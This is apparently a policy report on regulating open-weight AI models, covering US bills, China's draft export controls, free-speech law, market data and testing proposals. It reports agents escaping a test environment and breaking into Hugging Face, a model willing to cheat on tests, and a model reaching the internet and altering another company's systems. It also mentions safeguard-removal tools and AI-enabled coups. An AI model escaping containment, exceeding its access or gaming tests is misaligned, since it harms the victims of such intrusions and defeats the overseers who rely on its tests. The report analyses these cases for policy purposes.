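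None of the three bills appears to have become law by early December. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control Congress while Trump remains president, so supporters will need votes from both parties or at least his signature. On 2 December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

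The FRONTIER Act would have been the most useful of the three against the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because it covers internal use. OpenAI never planned to release the prototype, so a review before release would not have applied. But Commerce would have had to know about the escapes, and OpenAI itself missed their significance for weeks. The threshold is also high, and a break-in that exposes some private code, though serious, might not count as an imminent catastrophe.

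The same threshold would have made the June order against Fable harder to justify, because Commerce would have had to find more than a disputed way to bypass some safeguards. The bill would give the department clear authority to stop a model, but only for a much graver danger than Anthropic says Fable posed.

The American AI Security Act would be better suited to an American open-weight release, if the Commerce Department's regulations covered such models. While publication could still be prevented, officials would examine whether a model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Gottheimer argues that outside testers can help but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. A full 60-day review would use up about half the average lead that closed models have had over open ones, so defenders would need access during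 the review to benefit from it.

The rule on modified models would be harder to apply. A company that substantially modifies its own hosted model can send it back to the NSA, but if thousands of people modify a published model, they may not know the rule exists, and many will be outside the United States. Giving the NSA early access could also worry foreign customers, because the agency conducts hacking operations as well as defending American networks.

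Legislators can easily write a law as if every model were closed. Representative Ted Lieu's proposed AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their AI systems. If that included other people's copies of a published model, the law would in effect ban publishing weights. Senator Mark Warner's proposed SAFE AI Act would instead prohibit software designed to bypass AI safety controls. That could restrict tools like Heretic, but safety researchers would need an exception to keep testing safeguards.

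### China's control over its own developers

The Chinese government has more power over the next strong open-weight model than the US government does, because most of the developers are in China. Until recently it had mainly used that power to encourage developers to publish their models' weights. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, describes open weights as part of a national strategy that helps China guard against US limits on computing power.

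In July 2026, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. CNAS (2026) says the options went as far as barring public release. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* urged caution about the Reuters report because it relied on unnamed sources, who said the scope was still under discussion and the limits might apply only to future models. Moonshot published the weights of its K3 model later that month.

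The ministry went further on 16 October. Together with the Ministry of Science and Technology, it proposed 40 additions to China's list of technologies whose export it prohibits or restricts. According to ChinaTalk, developers would need a licence to export the weights and other core technology of a large model that met any one of these conditions:

- It took at least 10²⁶ operations to train.
- It has at least two trillion weights.
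- It ranks among the world's top ten in a recognised public evaluation, whether of overall performance, a specialised ability, safety, training efficiency or amount of use.

ChinaTalk found that no released Chinese model was thought to have reached the first threshold by 20 October, and that only four, including K3, had reached the second. None of Z.ai's models is that large, so the size rule would not cover GLM-5.3 despite its hacking ability. Developers could also design a model to stay just below two trillion weights. The top-ten condition is much broader and could cover GLM-5.3, but it is vague because rankings often disagree and the draft doesn't say which ones count.

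The ministry says the draft doesn't cover some hosted AI services that foreigners use through apps, websites or programming interfaces (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). This is almost the reverse of the American order in June, which blocked foreigners from using hosted models. China's approach would let its companies sell access to their models abroad while keeping the weights, so they could still cut customers off.

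The draft also exempts technology that is already public, which gives developers a reason to publish before the final rule takes effect. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, while the ministry was still accepting comments. The release shows that the draft didn't stop developers from publishing every strong model, but it doesn't show whether Moonshot hurried or had official approval.

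Some requirements took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register certain exports of the listed technologies in advance, including licensing the technologies to foreigners. The registration form also covers exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open publication. If so, officials could learn about a planned release in advance, even though they cannot yet refuse a licence for it.

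It is uncertain how strictly Beijing will use the new controls. The consultation closed on 15 November, and the ministry doesn't appear to have announced a final rule by early December. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes the draft as a potential shift in China's longstanding support for open-weight models. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke thinks Beijing is making clear that it can stop open releases, but isn't doing so now. Both views fit the evidence so far. A licensing system would let officials approve most releases and hold back a few, or change policy later without another public debate.

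### Are weights speech?

An American licensing scheme for weights would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The outcome would depend a lot on how judges classified weights and the purpose of the rule:

- If weights are speech and the government restricts them because of what they express, courts apply strict scrutiny. The government has to show that the restriction serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it.
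- If weights are speech but the government restricts them because of what they can do, courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny. The interest must be important, and the rule mustn't restrict much more speech than necessary.
- If weights aren't speech, the First Amendment adds little protection. A developer could still argue that an agency had exceeded its powers or acted arbitrarily.

*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that weights function mainly as instructions for a machine. Programmers read each other's source code to learn how a program works, but people don't read the trillions of numbers in a model's weights to learn each other's ideas. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

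An essay in Lawfare takes the opposing view that language models are models of human expression and have a clear claim to be treated as pure speech. Developers do choose how a model should talk and what it should refuse, but this argument seems stronger against a law that dictates a model's political opinions than against one that tests whether the model can hack into a hospital's computers. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, also in Lawfare, takes a middle position. It points out that a model can express an opinion that neither its user nor anyone at its developer holds, but accepts that some laws on weights and outputs could be unconstitutional.

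A dispute over encryption in the 1990s offers arguments to both sides. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule requiring him to get a licence before publishing encryption source code online. A federal appeals panel ruled in his favour in 1999, partly because the rule gave officials too much discretion and courts too little chance to review their decisions. The full court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so the decision never became a binding precedent. Weights are also much less readable than Bernstein's code.

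Vagle recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme for weights without waiting for courts to decide whether they are required. This makes practical sense, because a single ruling could otherwise strike down the whole scheme just when officials needed it. The Supreme Court described the basic protections in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship. Officials who want to prevent publication must act within a short, fixed time, go to court themselves and prove their case, and the court must decide promptly. Later cases also require clear standards, so that officials can't favour speakers they like.

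The June letter met none of these conditions. It was secret, gave no public standard for lifting the order and had no fixed end date. Dario Amodei had argued days earlier that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but on the basis of outside assessments and with protection against political favouritism. The American AI Security Act comes closer, since it sets a deadline for the government's review and lets the developer release the model if the government misses it. To meet the *Freedman* standard, it would also have to make the NSA justify a refusal quickly in court, where a judge could examine secret test results in private.

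There is a good argument for letting officials stop the publication of open weights for a few weeks while a judge decides whether the model is safe. A developer whose model is found safe loses some time and perhaps some customers, but weights that have already been published can't be recalled if the judge finds the model dangerous.

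## Do limits on open release make large developers less accountable?

Limits on open release can make large developers less accountable, mainly by removing an alternative that no large developer controls. Customers could no longer switch to a model they run themselves, and people investigating a company might need help from that company or one of its few rivals. The loss of public inspection is smaller than it seems, because the largest developers already keep their best models closed and a model's weights reveal little about what its developer does.

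### Open weights as a check on large companies

On 24 July 2026, eight days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, 25 companies and other organisations published an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories argue that a customer who can download a model isn't locked into one supplier. They expect competition among developers, cloud companies and chipmakers to lower costs. They also argue that outsiders can look for weaknesses in an open model, while a closed one can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". They admit that a developer loses control of published weights, but think defenders need models as capable as those attackers will use.

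The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to spread through the economy gradually, as earlier technologies did, and worry more about people using it to gain power than about a model escaping control. They argue that limiting who can have powerful models would concentrate the market and make it fragile. If thousands of products rely on one model, an attacker who finds a weakness in it can exploit them all, much as worms spread in the 2000s because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. If only a few companies know how to build the strongest models, only their own researchers have the deep access that safety research needs.

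Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this advice depends on their view of AI. If a future system became far more capable than people and escaped control, governments would have been better off with only a few developers to watch. They still recommend promoting open models, but cautiously and while preparing to change course.

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that open models reduce the need to trust AI companies. A hospital that uses a hosted model has to rely on the provider's promise to keep patients' data private, but one that runs the model itself needn't send the data to anyone. Auditors and regulators can also test an open model for backdoors or propaganda without asking its developer.

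### Exclusive access and the seizure of power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that concentration could also be dangerous more directly, because exclusive access to powerful AI could help a small group seize control of a country. A coup normally depends on many soldiers, officials and specialists, some of whom may refuse to take part. If AI systems could do their work, the leaders of a company or government would need far fewer people to cooperate.

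*Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this argument to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's selected partners, including Apple, Google and JP Morgan Chase, used the model to defend important software. Mozilla's repairs to Firefox show why it can be sensible to let defenders go first, and nothing suggests that these partners planned an attack. But for a few months this small group had an ability that others lacked, and the concern is that the same ability would let fewer people, with less expertise, disrupt valuable digital infrastructure when they chose.

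Publishing weights would end that exclusivity, but it would also help anyone else who wanted to attack. It wouldn't give everyone equal power either, because the companies would still have most of the chips. According to NeuronFeed's *Open-weight AI models capture majority of production tokens*, serving K3 takes at least 64 chips, in eight servers of eight. Its weights alone would fit on 24. If the 64 chips were H100s, OpenAI had enough computing power at the end of 2025 for about 27,000 such sets. A university with one set would have the same model but could do only a tiny fraction of the work.

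Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing powerful capabilities among several independent parties. A company could do this without publishing anything, for example by giving hosted access to a legislature's own experts. But that would be a weak protection if the company could end their access as soon as they objected.

The small group could also be inside a government. Dawn reports that after the June order against Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to let the US government approve every customer for its newest model, GPT-5.6. Kapoor and Narayanan warn about this kind of power in their 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Like Toner, they think governments would need ever more control to hold abilities back for more than a few months, in this case control over which models companies may release. They ask supporters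 of limits to say in advance where that control would stop.

### What Amodei accepts and disputes

Anthropic didn't sign the letter. On 27 July, it published a reply in which Dario Amodei denied that the company had ever advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good" and agreed that they widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. He also saw no point in stopping American businesses from using Chinese models, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the criminals he worries about.

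Amodei's disagreement with the signatories is about safety. They think open weights make safeguards easier to develop and help defenders, and he considers the opposite at least as likely. His main example is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials. Defending against such a weapon would take years even in the best case.

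Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this is a reason to restrict models. A terrorist still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can control access to materials and equipment whether the instructions came from a model or a website. They are right that screening DNA orders is worthwhile in any case. Their argument supports building defences, but it doesn't show that today's defences are good enough, and their follow-up essay describes government work on them as underwhelming. Until the defences improve, a model that removes one of a terrorist's obstacles makes an attack more likely to succeed.

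Kapoor and Narayanan have a stronger case on hacking. Programs that automatically find software flaws have been freely available for years, and they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have fuller access to their own systems. Even so, Kapoor and Narayanan expect a rough transition and name schools, hospitals and power grids among the systems at real risk.

Amodei's remedies for misuse include compulsory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. That would make a developer answer to officials before a release. It wouldn't help a customer whose supplier raised its prices or cut off access. Those risks were a large part of the signatories' worry.

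### Are a few companies easier to regulate?

California could subpoena OpenAI because one company had the records of what its agents had done. A thousand people running the same agents on rented chips would have been much harder to question. This advantage of closed models would grow if models became more dangerous.

But a company that is easy to find may still be hard to control, as California's small maximum fine and the dispute over OpenAI's answers show. Having fewer companies also makes each one harder to do without. A regulator's threat to take a model offline is more credible if customers can switch to another the same day.

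The June suspension of Fable was a mild test of this, because the model had been available for only four days and customers could go back to Anthropic's older Opus 4.8. Vercel, a company that routes requests to many different models, reports in its *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) that its customers sent Fable 22 requests for every 100 they sent to Opus 4.8 in those four days. If hospitals and banks had depended on Fable for years and had nothing comparable, the Commerce Department might have been much more reluctant to act. By giving customers an alternative, open models can make it easier for a regulator to act against a large company, even though they weaken the regulator's control over misuse.

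### What weights reveal about a company

Access to a model's weights helps outsiders judge the product without relying on the company's explanation, but it is much less useful for judging the company's conduct, which is the focus of accountability in Bovens's sense.

| Question | Can outsiders answer it from the weights? |
|---|---|
| Could the model help with a cyberattack if someone removed its safeguards? | Often, by removing them and testing it |
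| Does it repeat a government's propaganda? | Largely, by asking it many questions |
| Does it contain a hidden backdoor? | Sometimes, but a search can miss one |
| Which dangers did the developer's tests reveal, and what did managers do about them? | No |
| Does the developer use a stronger model internally? | No |
| Have its agents broken into anyone's computers? | No |

The Hugging Face breach shows how much outsiders can't learn from a model's weights. Uren (2026) notes in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI hadn't released. If OpenAI had published GPT-5.6 Sol's weights on the day it came out, researchers might have found that the model was willing to cheat on tests, which would have been a useful warning. But they couldn't have learned from the weights that agents had been escaping from a test environment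 since May, or that staff had seen an alarm and let the test continue. When OpenAI (2026) announced its role, it said that its own Safety and Security Committee would oversee the review. Access to the company's logs and staff would help an outsider check that review far more than access to its weights.

Limits on open release also wouldn't change what outsiders can inspect at OpenAI or Anthropic, which already keep their best models closed. A ban on publishing strong weights would stop researchers from examining the next Kimi or GLM, so its direct effect would mostly be to reduce inspection of the companies that are now most open about their models.

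Limits on open release would, however, weaken accountability indirectly, because researchers develop their skills on open models. The Waterloo team, for example, could test the safeguards of 21 models because anyone could download them. Regulators need to hire people with these skills. Asawa and Gonzalez argue in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* that regulation will fail if nearly everyone who understands frontier models works for the companies that build them. Those companies also decide which outside evaluators get access, what they may examine and how much they may publish.

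Asawa and Gonzalez don't think open weights solve the accountability problem. Open models that are clearly weaker than the closed ones avoid much of the danger but leave power with the large developers, and nobody can yet enforce safeguards on a stronger open model after release. They want permanently funded public-interest institutions that do frontier research and have secure access to companies' models. Such an institution could examine a closed model in depth without making its weights public. It would be expensive, and it would need access that companies couldn't withdraw after a critical finding.

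### Hugging Face's investigation

The best evidence that open weights can help hold a large developer to account comes from the same breach. After discovering the intrusion, Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyze. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it first tried using frontier models through commercial APIs. Its requests contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards, which couldn't tell a victim from an attacker, blocked them.

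Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware. The model helped the company reconstruct the timeline, identify the login details the intruders had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours, while similar work usually takes days. The attack records and the login details in them never left the company's systems.

Hugging Face could therefore investigate without any AI developer's permission. This mattered because OpenAI, a leading developer, didn't yet know that its own agents had carried out the attack. Hugging Face hasn't named the providers it tried first, but if OpenAI was one of them, Hugging Face was trying to send its evidence to the company responsible.

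This is one case, and it supports only part of the argument. GLM-5.2 could show what the intruders had done but not whose they were. OpenAI had to work that out from its own records. A smaller victim might also have lacked the hardware or staff to use the model this way.

The case does show how delaying an open release could hurt defenders. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in mid-June, about a month before the attack. If a 60-day review had applied to it, Hugging Face would have had to use an older open model, which may or may not have been good enough to read logs. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready before an incident, but says its experience is no argument against safeguards on hosted models. Providers could verify security teams in advance and relax some refusals for them. That would solve most of the problem, but it wouldn't help a victim who suspected the provider.

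### Have customers left?

Customers have moved a lot of work to open models, at least on the services that publish figures. One such service, OpenRouter, lets software developers switch easily between models. Open models had about 22–25% of its volume for most of 2025, according to the investor Tunguz (2025). By 14 April 2026, Chinese laboratories that publish weights had more than half of the volume that Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) tracked. In a snapshot from early June, Tunguz put open models at 69.1% of the volume he could classify.

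Dawn reports that the combined OpenRouter share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55% in January to 33% in June. Most of that fall came before the order against Fable on 12 June, so the order can't have been the main cause.

The Vercel figures give a better view of companies' live products. They also separate token counts from spending, which Vercel estimates from list prices.

| Month in 2026 | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending |
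|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | Under 4% |
| June | 29% | Just under 4% |
| July | 36% | Nearly 9% |

The July figures come from Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls*. A rough comparison of prices follows from the shares:

price ratio = (closed spending share ÷ closed token share) ÷ (open spending share ÷ open token share)

In June, this works out at (96 ÷ 71) ÷ (4 ÷ 29), so a token from a closed model cost about ten times as much as one from an open model. In July it cost about six times as much. The drop suggests that customers were starting to use open models for more valuable work, or at least to choose more expensive ones.

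Closed developers still received most of the spending on the service. In June, four American laboratories took 95% of it, and Anthropic alone took 61%. Anthropic's share was at least 72% for programming agents and some other work in which mistakes have serious consequences. According to Vercel, the price per token of closed frontier models rose by about 12% that month while open models were gaining volume. Some of the rise may reflect customers choosing more expensive models, and prices might have risen further without competition from open models. But the figures don't support a strong version of the signatories' claim that open weights drive down costs. Open models have made simple work much cheaper but seem to have done little so far to restrain prices for the hardest work.

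Customers didn't rush to open models when Fable was suspended under the June order. On 24 June, twelve days into the suspension, open models had 28.4% of Vercel's tokens, almost exactly their average for the month, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). Their share reached 62% on 22 August, but by then Fable had been back for seven weeks. K3 had also come out, and new releases usually bring a surge in use.

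Some companies may switch later, since they may need weeks to test a replacement. Haitham Mengad, who co-founded a music start-up, told Dawn that losing Fable was "a powerful moment" that made him see open models as an alternative. The order probably pushed some customers toward open models, but the figures can't show how many.

Losing share is also a mild punishment in a growing market. OpenRouter's total volume grew about elevenfold in the year to April. A company whose share fell from 50% to 20% over that year would still have handled more than four times as many tokens as before. Customers punish what they can see, such as high prices, refusals and suspensions. They can't leave over a break-in they haven't heard about, and they may not mind a danger that falls on someone else.

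### When duties push use elsewhere

Strict duties on a few companies can become less effective if users move to developers without those duties. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* that foreign governments and businesses learned from the June order not to rely on American models. They point out that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 a day later and advertised it as free of borders, and that Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model based on Qwen the day after that. The order may have influenced the advertising and the timing, but it can't have been the reason anyone built the models, because building them would have taken much longer than a day or two.

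Someone who switches from GPT to an open Chinese model probably moves to a model that American state safety laws don't cover, because even the largest Chinese training runs have probably stayed below those laws' computing threshold. Some of those runs probably exceed the EU's lower threshold.

Annual audits are particularly exposed to this problem. Suppose a large developer releases a model with a new ability on 1 January 2028, at the start of its first audit year under the Illinois law. If open models are four months behind, one of them matches it around 1 May, eight months before the audit year ends. In general:

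months left in the audit year when an open model catches up = 12 − months already gone − lag in months

If open models lag closed ones by four months, a closed model released in the first eight months of the audit year will be matched by an open one before the year ends. If new closed models are equally likely to appear at any time, this happens in two-thirds of cases. The auditor might confirm in 2029 that the company had carefully restricted an ability that anyone with enough chips had been able to use since May. California's quarterly summaries are better timed, because even one that arrived three months after the release would leave officials a month to act.

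The audit would still be worth having because it could reveal that a company broke its promises about one model, and such a company may well do so again with the next, stronger one. But the audit can't control who ends up with the ability, so governments shouldn't rely on it for that.

Duties can also affect what developers publish. According to AI Frontiers, laws that start to apply at a certain size or cost make open release suddenly harder at that threshold, because a developer that can't control copies of its model has more trouble complying with licensing rules or limiting its liability. An American company near the threshold might keep its model closed or publish a weaker one, and users would download a Chinese model instead. In December 2026, Amazon's Ergo was well behind the best Chinese open model, but training costs and commercial strategy could explain that gap even without such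 laws.

There is little evidence that safety duties alone have driven customers away. OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's share of OpenRouter was falling from January 2026, the month SB 53 took effect, but a duty to publish a safety framework doesn't change what a customer pays or which questions a model will answer. Governments can probably demand more reports and audits from large developers without driving many users elsewhere. Orders that suspend a model or force it to refuse legitimate work are more likely to make users leave.

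### Who gains from each position

Nearly everyone in this argument has money at stake. The signatories include Nvidia and IBM, whose sales grow with the use of open models; Microsoft and Dell, which sell hosting or servers; and Hugging Face, which distributes open models. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in start-ups that want cheaper AI. Chinese developers also have practical reasons to release open models. Zixuan Li of Z.ai told ChinaTalk in November 2025 that being open was necessary "for people to use our models", as Uren recounts.

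Anthropic, which earns its money from closed models, would gain if open ones disappeared. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that White House adviser David Sacks and others accused the company of using safety to protect its business. Amodei acknowledged that a ban on open models would shield companies like his from competition, but said this had never been his goal. Uren cites an unnamed source close to the Trump administration who claimed that leading laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban every three to five months. The source didn't say which laboratories.

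Commercial interest doesn't predict every position. Google and OpenAI sell closed models, yet both signed the letter a few days late. They also publish smaller open models, and by then not signing had become embarrassing for Anthropic. Researchers can have ties to signatories too. Kapoor is a senior fellow at Mozilla, which signed the letter, though he and Narayanan had argued against limits more than a year earlier.

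This is a good reason to look for evidence that doesn't come from the person making the claim, though it doesn't make any argument wrong. Anyone can check the signatories' promise of lower costs against market prices. Amodei's fear that biology favours attackers is harder to test safely, and being wrong about it would be much worse.

### When the two aims conflict

Limiting the spread of capable models conflicts most with holding developers accountable when the dangerous ability is also the one customers want. Hacking is hard to separate from programming, so a limit on publishing models that are good at both would remove competition from the market for programming models, where most of the spending already goes to Anthropic. The conflict is small in virology, because nearly all customers could replace a closed model with an open one that lacked specialised virology abilities.

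A short limit on open release would be less harmful than a permanent one. If a government held back a strong open model for a few weeks so that defenders could fix software, customers would use last month's open model in the meantime. But if a permanent rule kept open models well behind closed ones, everyone who needed the newest abilities would depend on a few companies indefinitely, and so would anyone investigating those companies.

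Accountability and limits on open release support each other when a rule gives outsiders information but not the weights. Prompt incident reports, independent evaluators and whistleblower protection can all expose bad conduct at a closed developer. They also warn defenders about a capability in the months before an open model has it. Narayanan and Kapoor support incident reporting and whistleblower protection whether AI turns out to be an ordinary technology or an extremely dangerous one, and Amodei's position is compatible with both measures.

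These measures become more important if a government limits open release, because customers and investigators then have fewer alternatives. In particular, the government would need to make sure that the next victim of a break-in can get help from a closed model even when the model's developer is a suspect.

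## Which combined rules have been proposed, and how do they compare?

Most proposals that address both problems fall into four groups. Governments could test all highly capable models in the same way, restrict access further when tests show greater risk, offer large developers antitrust protection in exchange for open releases, or leave most releases alone and spend heavily on defences. None of these would stop a foreign developer that ignores American law, but defences would still protect people from that developer's models, which the other three would not.

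Two hypothetical cases help show how the proposed rules differ. In the first, an American start-up wants to publish a model with 30 billion weights that drafts and translates business letters. In the second, a foreign developer publishes a frontier model that can break into well-defended networks, and neither the developer nor its government cooperates with American regulators.

| | Equal testing | Tiered release | Antitrust exchange | Light limits and defences |
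|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold | Congress or a regulator | A safety institute or standards body | Congress, when it writes the terms | The developer, for its own releases |
| Who tests | A government body or private assessors | An independent body | An independent evaluator | The developer, then outsiders after release |
| Who can appeal | A developer whose model fails | A developer that disputes its tier | A company that loses its protection | Nobody needs to, because no official blocks the release |
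| How it reaches foreign developers | Through hosts and access to the US market | Through hosts and agreements between countries | By competing with their models | It protects their possible victims |
| What restrains closed developers | The same tests | Rules on who gets access, with records of use | Competition from open models | Competition and existing law |

The row on appeals assumes ordinary US law, which generally lets a company ask a court to review an agency's final decision. Dario Amodei's July statement for Anthropic, for example, calls for compulsory tests but doesn't specify an appeal process or who would do the testing.

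### The same tests for open and closed models

In 2024, NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, recommended criteria for deciding which models need testing before their developers publish the weights. Amodei would also test closed models for cyber, biological and alignment risks (a model may act against its developer's intentions), but would exempt weaker models built by start-ups and universities. OpenAI asked Congress in September for compulsory tests based on capability, independent assessment and checks that a model must pass before release, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

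A law along these lines would probably work as follows:

1. Congress or a regulator decides which abilities make a model subject to the full tests.
2. The developer runs a quick screening test. If the model is clearly below the threshold, the developer can release it.
3. If not, an evaluator tests the model. For an open release, the evaluator also removes the safeguards and fine-tunes the model, as an attacker would.
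4. The developer can release a model that passes. It has to change or withhold one that fails.

Publishing a model's weights is a poor reason to exempt it from testing, as Meta's Muse Spark models show. During a security test, the closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet because of the testing company's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that it makes no sense to exempt version 1.2 for this reason from the tests that version 1.1 needed. If anything, version 1.2 needs them more, because Meta won't be able to withdraw it.

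Open and closed models can take the same tests but face different pass marks. Tse and colleagues want stricter triggers for open models because nobody can monitor the copies. Amodei would rather use the tests to find out whether open models are riskier. The two approaches may give similar results if evaluators test what a model could do after an attacker modifies it.

The start-up's translation model would pass the screening and could be released the same day. The foreign model would avoid the tests altogether. Provos (2026) raises this objection in *WHEN AI SAFETY BECOMES A COMPETITIVE MOAT*, arguing that the rule binds law-abiding American companies while open-weight models' capabilities spread beyond its reach.

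MacCarthy proposes banning models that fail testing, enforcing the ban through Hugging Face and the cloud companies, and making testing a condition of selling in the United States. He compares this to gun laws, which can improve public safety even though some criminals still get guns. A ban would probably keep most businesses away from a dangerous model. But the comparison is weak for determined attackers, because smugglers have to obtain each gun separately, while anyone can copy a file for almost nothing. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and hopes that China would cooperate at least on preventing biological weapons.

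A more common complaint is that large developers would end up controlling the testers. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks and other critics see a risk of regulatory capture, in which companies shape safety rules to keep out competitors. A company with hundreds of safety staff can handle complicated tests much more easily than a small rival. The testers may also depend on the company for access, future work or their next job.

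Government testers could reduce this problem. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private testing industry. It was assessing a plan in which CAISI would have to test each frontier model before release but couldn't block it. Developers could also go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the rule's strength would depend on CAISI's staffing. Even independent testers could fail if they had too little time or authority. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three federal bills that would give the government authority to block dangerous models.

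Supporters of open models also worry that a regulator could later lower the threshold until it covers harmless models. The commentator thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, replies that no law can guarantee every open release and also prevent catastrophic misuse. He is right, but the regulator's power to move the threshold should still be limited. Congress could require the regulator to publish its reasons for a change and let affected developers challenge it in court.

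### How long is a test worth waiting for?

Testing delays safe models as well as dangerous ones. Suppose an open model would be worth 10 units a month to its users for the next 12 months, until better models replace it. There is a 5% chance that it is dangerous, in which case publishing it would cause 500 units of harm. These numbers are invented.

value of immediate release = 10 × 12 − 0.05 × 500 = 95

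Now suppose a test finds 80% of dangerous models and never fails a safe one, and the developer permanently withholds any model that fails. There is then a 4% chance that the test stops the model, a 96% chance that the model comes out, and a 1% chance that it comes out and is dangerous. If the test takes *d* months:

value with testing = 0.96 × 10 × (12 − *d*) − 0.01 × 500

A one-month test gives a value of 100.6, which is better than immediate release, but a two-month test gives 91, which is worse. The break-even delay is about 1.6 months, or 48 days. With these numbers, the basic 30-day review in the American AI Security Act would be worthwhile, but a full 60-day review would not.

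Other plausible numbers change the answer:

| Change to the example | Immediate release | One-month test | Break-even delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 100.6 | 1.6 months |
| The chance of danger is 1% | 115 | 108.1 | 0.3 months |
| The harm is 1,000 | 70 | 95.6 | 3.7 months |
| The harm is 200, because a host can withdraw the model | 110 | 103.6 | 0.3 months |
| The test finds only 40% of dangerous models | 95 | 92.8 | 0.8 months |
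| The test also fails 5% of safe models | 95 | 95.4 | 1.0 month |

The start-up's translation model is too unlikely to be dangerous to justify a month's wait, which is a good reason to exempt it. It may also be reasonable to test a closed model for less time than an equally capable open one if its host could limit the harm after release.

The value of waiting also depends on marginal risk, which is much lower if a foreign developer has already published an equally dangerous model. But the example assumes that every month of testing is a month of lost use. If the model would be useful for a full 12 months whenever it came out, testing would give a value of 110.2, ignoring the loss from starting later. Evaluators can also save time by testing while the developer prepares the release.

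Averages can hide how bad the worst outcome is. The two-month test lowers the average value from 95 to 91 but cuts the chance of serious harm from 5% to 1%. A government might reasonably accept the lower average if the harm would be a pandemic.

The example also shows why developers may not test enough voluntarily. If a company collected all the benefits and paid for none of the harm, immediate release would be worth 120 to it, and a one-month test would reduce that to 105.6 even though the public would gain from the test.

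### Tiered release

Equal testing ends in a decision to release or withhold the model, while tiered release adds options in between. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes, such as AISI, to set risk thresholds and testing methods. Most models could stay open. For a riskier model with clear scientific value, approved researchers could download the weights or experiment with the model in a sandbox without receiving the weights.

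Toh and Jain propose three tiers:

- **AI for Learning.** These models have deliberately limited abilities. Anyone can download them, and users can stay anonymous.
- **AI for Exploration.** These are more capable models for research, software development and business. The less capable ones may have open weights. Users of the others have to register, prove their identity and accept monitoring.
- **Full-Scale Frontier AI.** Only vetted organisations can use these models, and the public can't download the weights. The operator records use and can cut users off.

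An independent body would rate each model's capability, autonomy, the possible consequences in its field, and its intended use and demonstrated safety. Each model would go in the highest tier that any of these ratings indicates. On autonomy, for instance, a model that only answers prompts scores 0, and one that can acquire resources or create other agents scores 4.

The start-up's model would probably fall in the lower part of the middle tier, so it could still have open weights. But Toh and Jain would give any model with removable safeguards the narrowest access its tier allows, or provisionally move it up a tier. Practically every open model has removable safeguards, so a strict regulator could restrict a harmless translation tool. The start-up would need a way to argue that removing the safeguards makes little difference if the model isn't capable enough to do serious harm.

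The foreign model would belong in the top tier, but its developer could publish it anyway. Toh and Jain suggest an international standards body like the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the technical rules that let computers communicate. Companies follow those rules largely because equipment that doesn't follow them may not connect to other equipment. But a model works just as well if its developer ignores an access tier, so governments would still need to enforce the standard.

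The top tier could restrain closed developers, because a public body would set the conditions of access and outside auditors would have a right to structured access. At present the companies mostly decide both. But the strongest models would stay with the same few companies, so tiering would do less to reduce their economic power. AI Frontiers warns that keeping the most capable models behind paywalls could create "digital feudalism".

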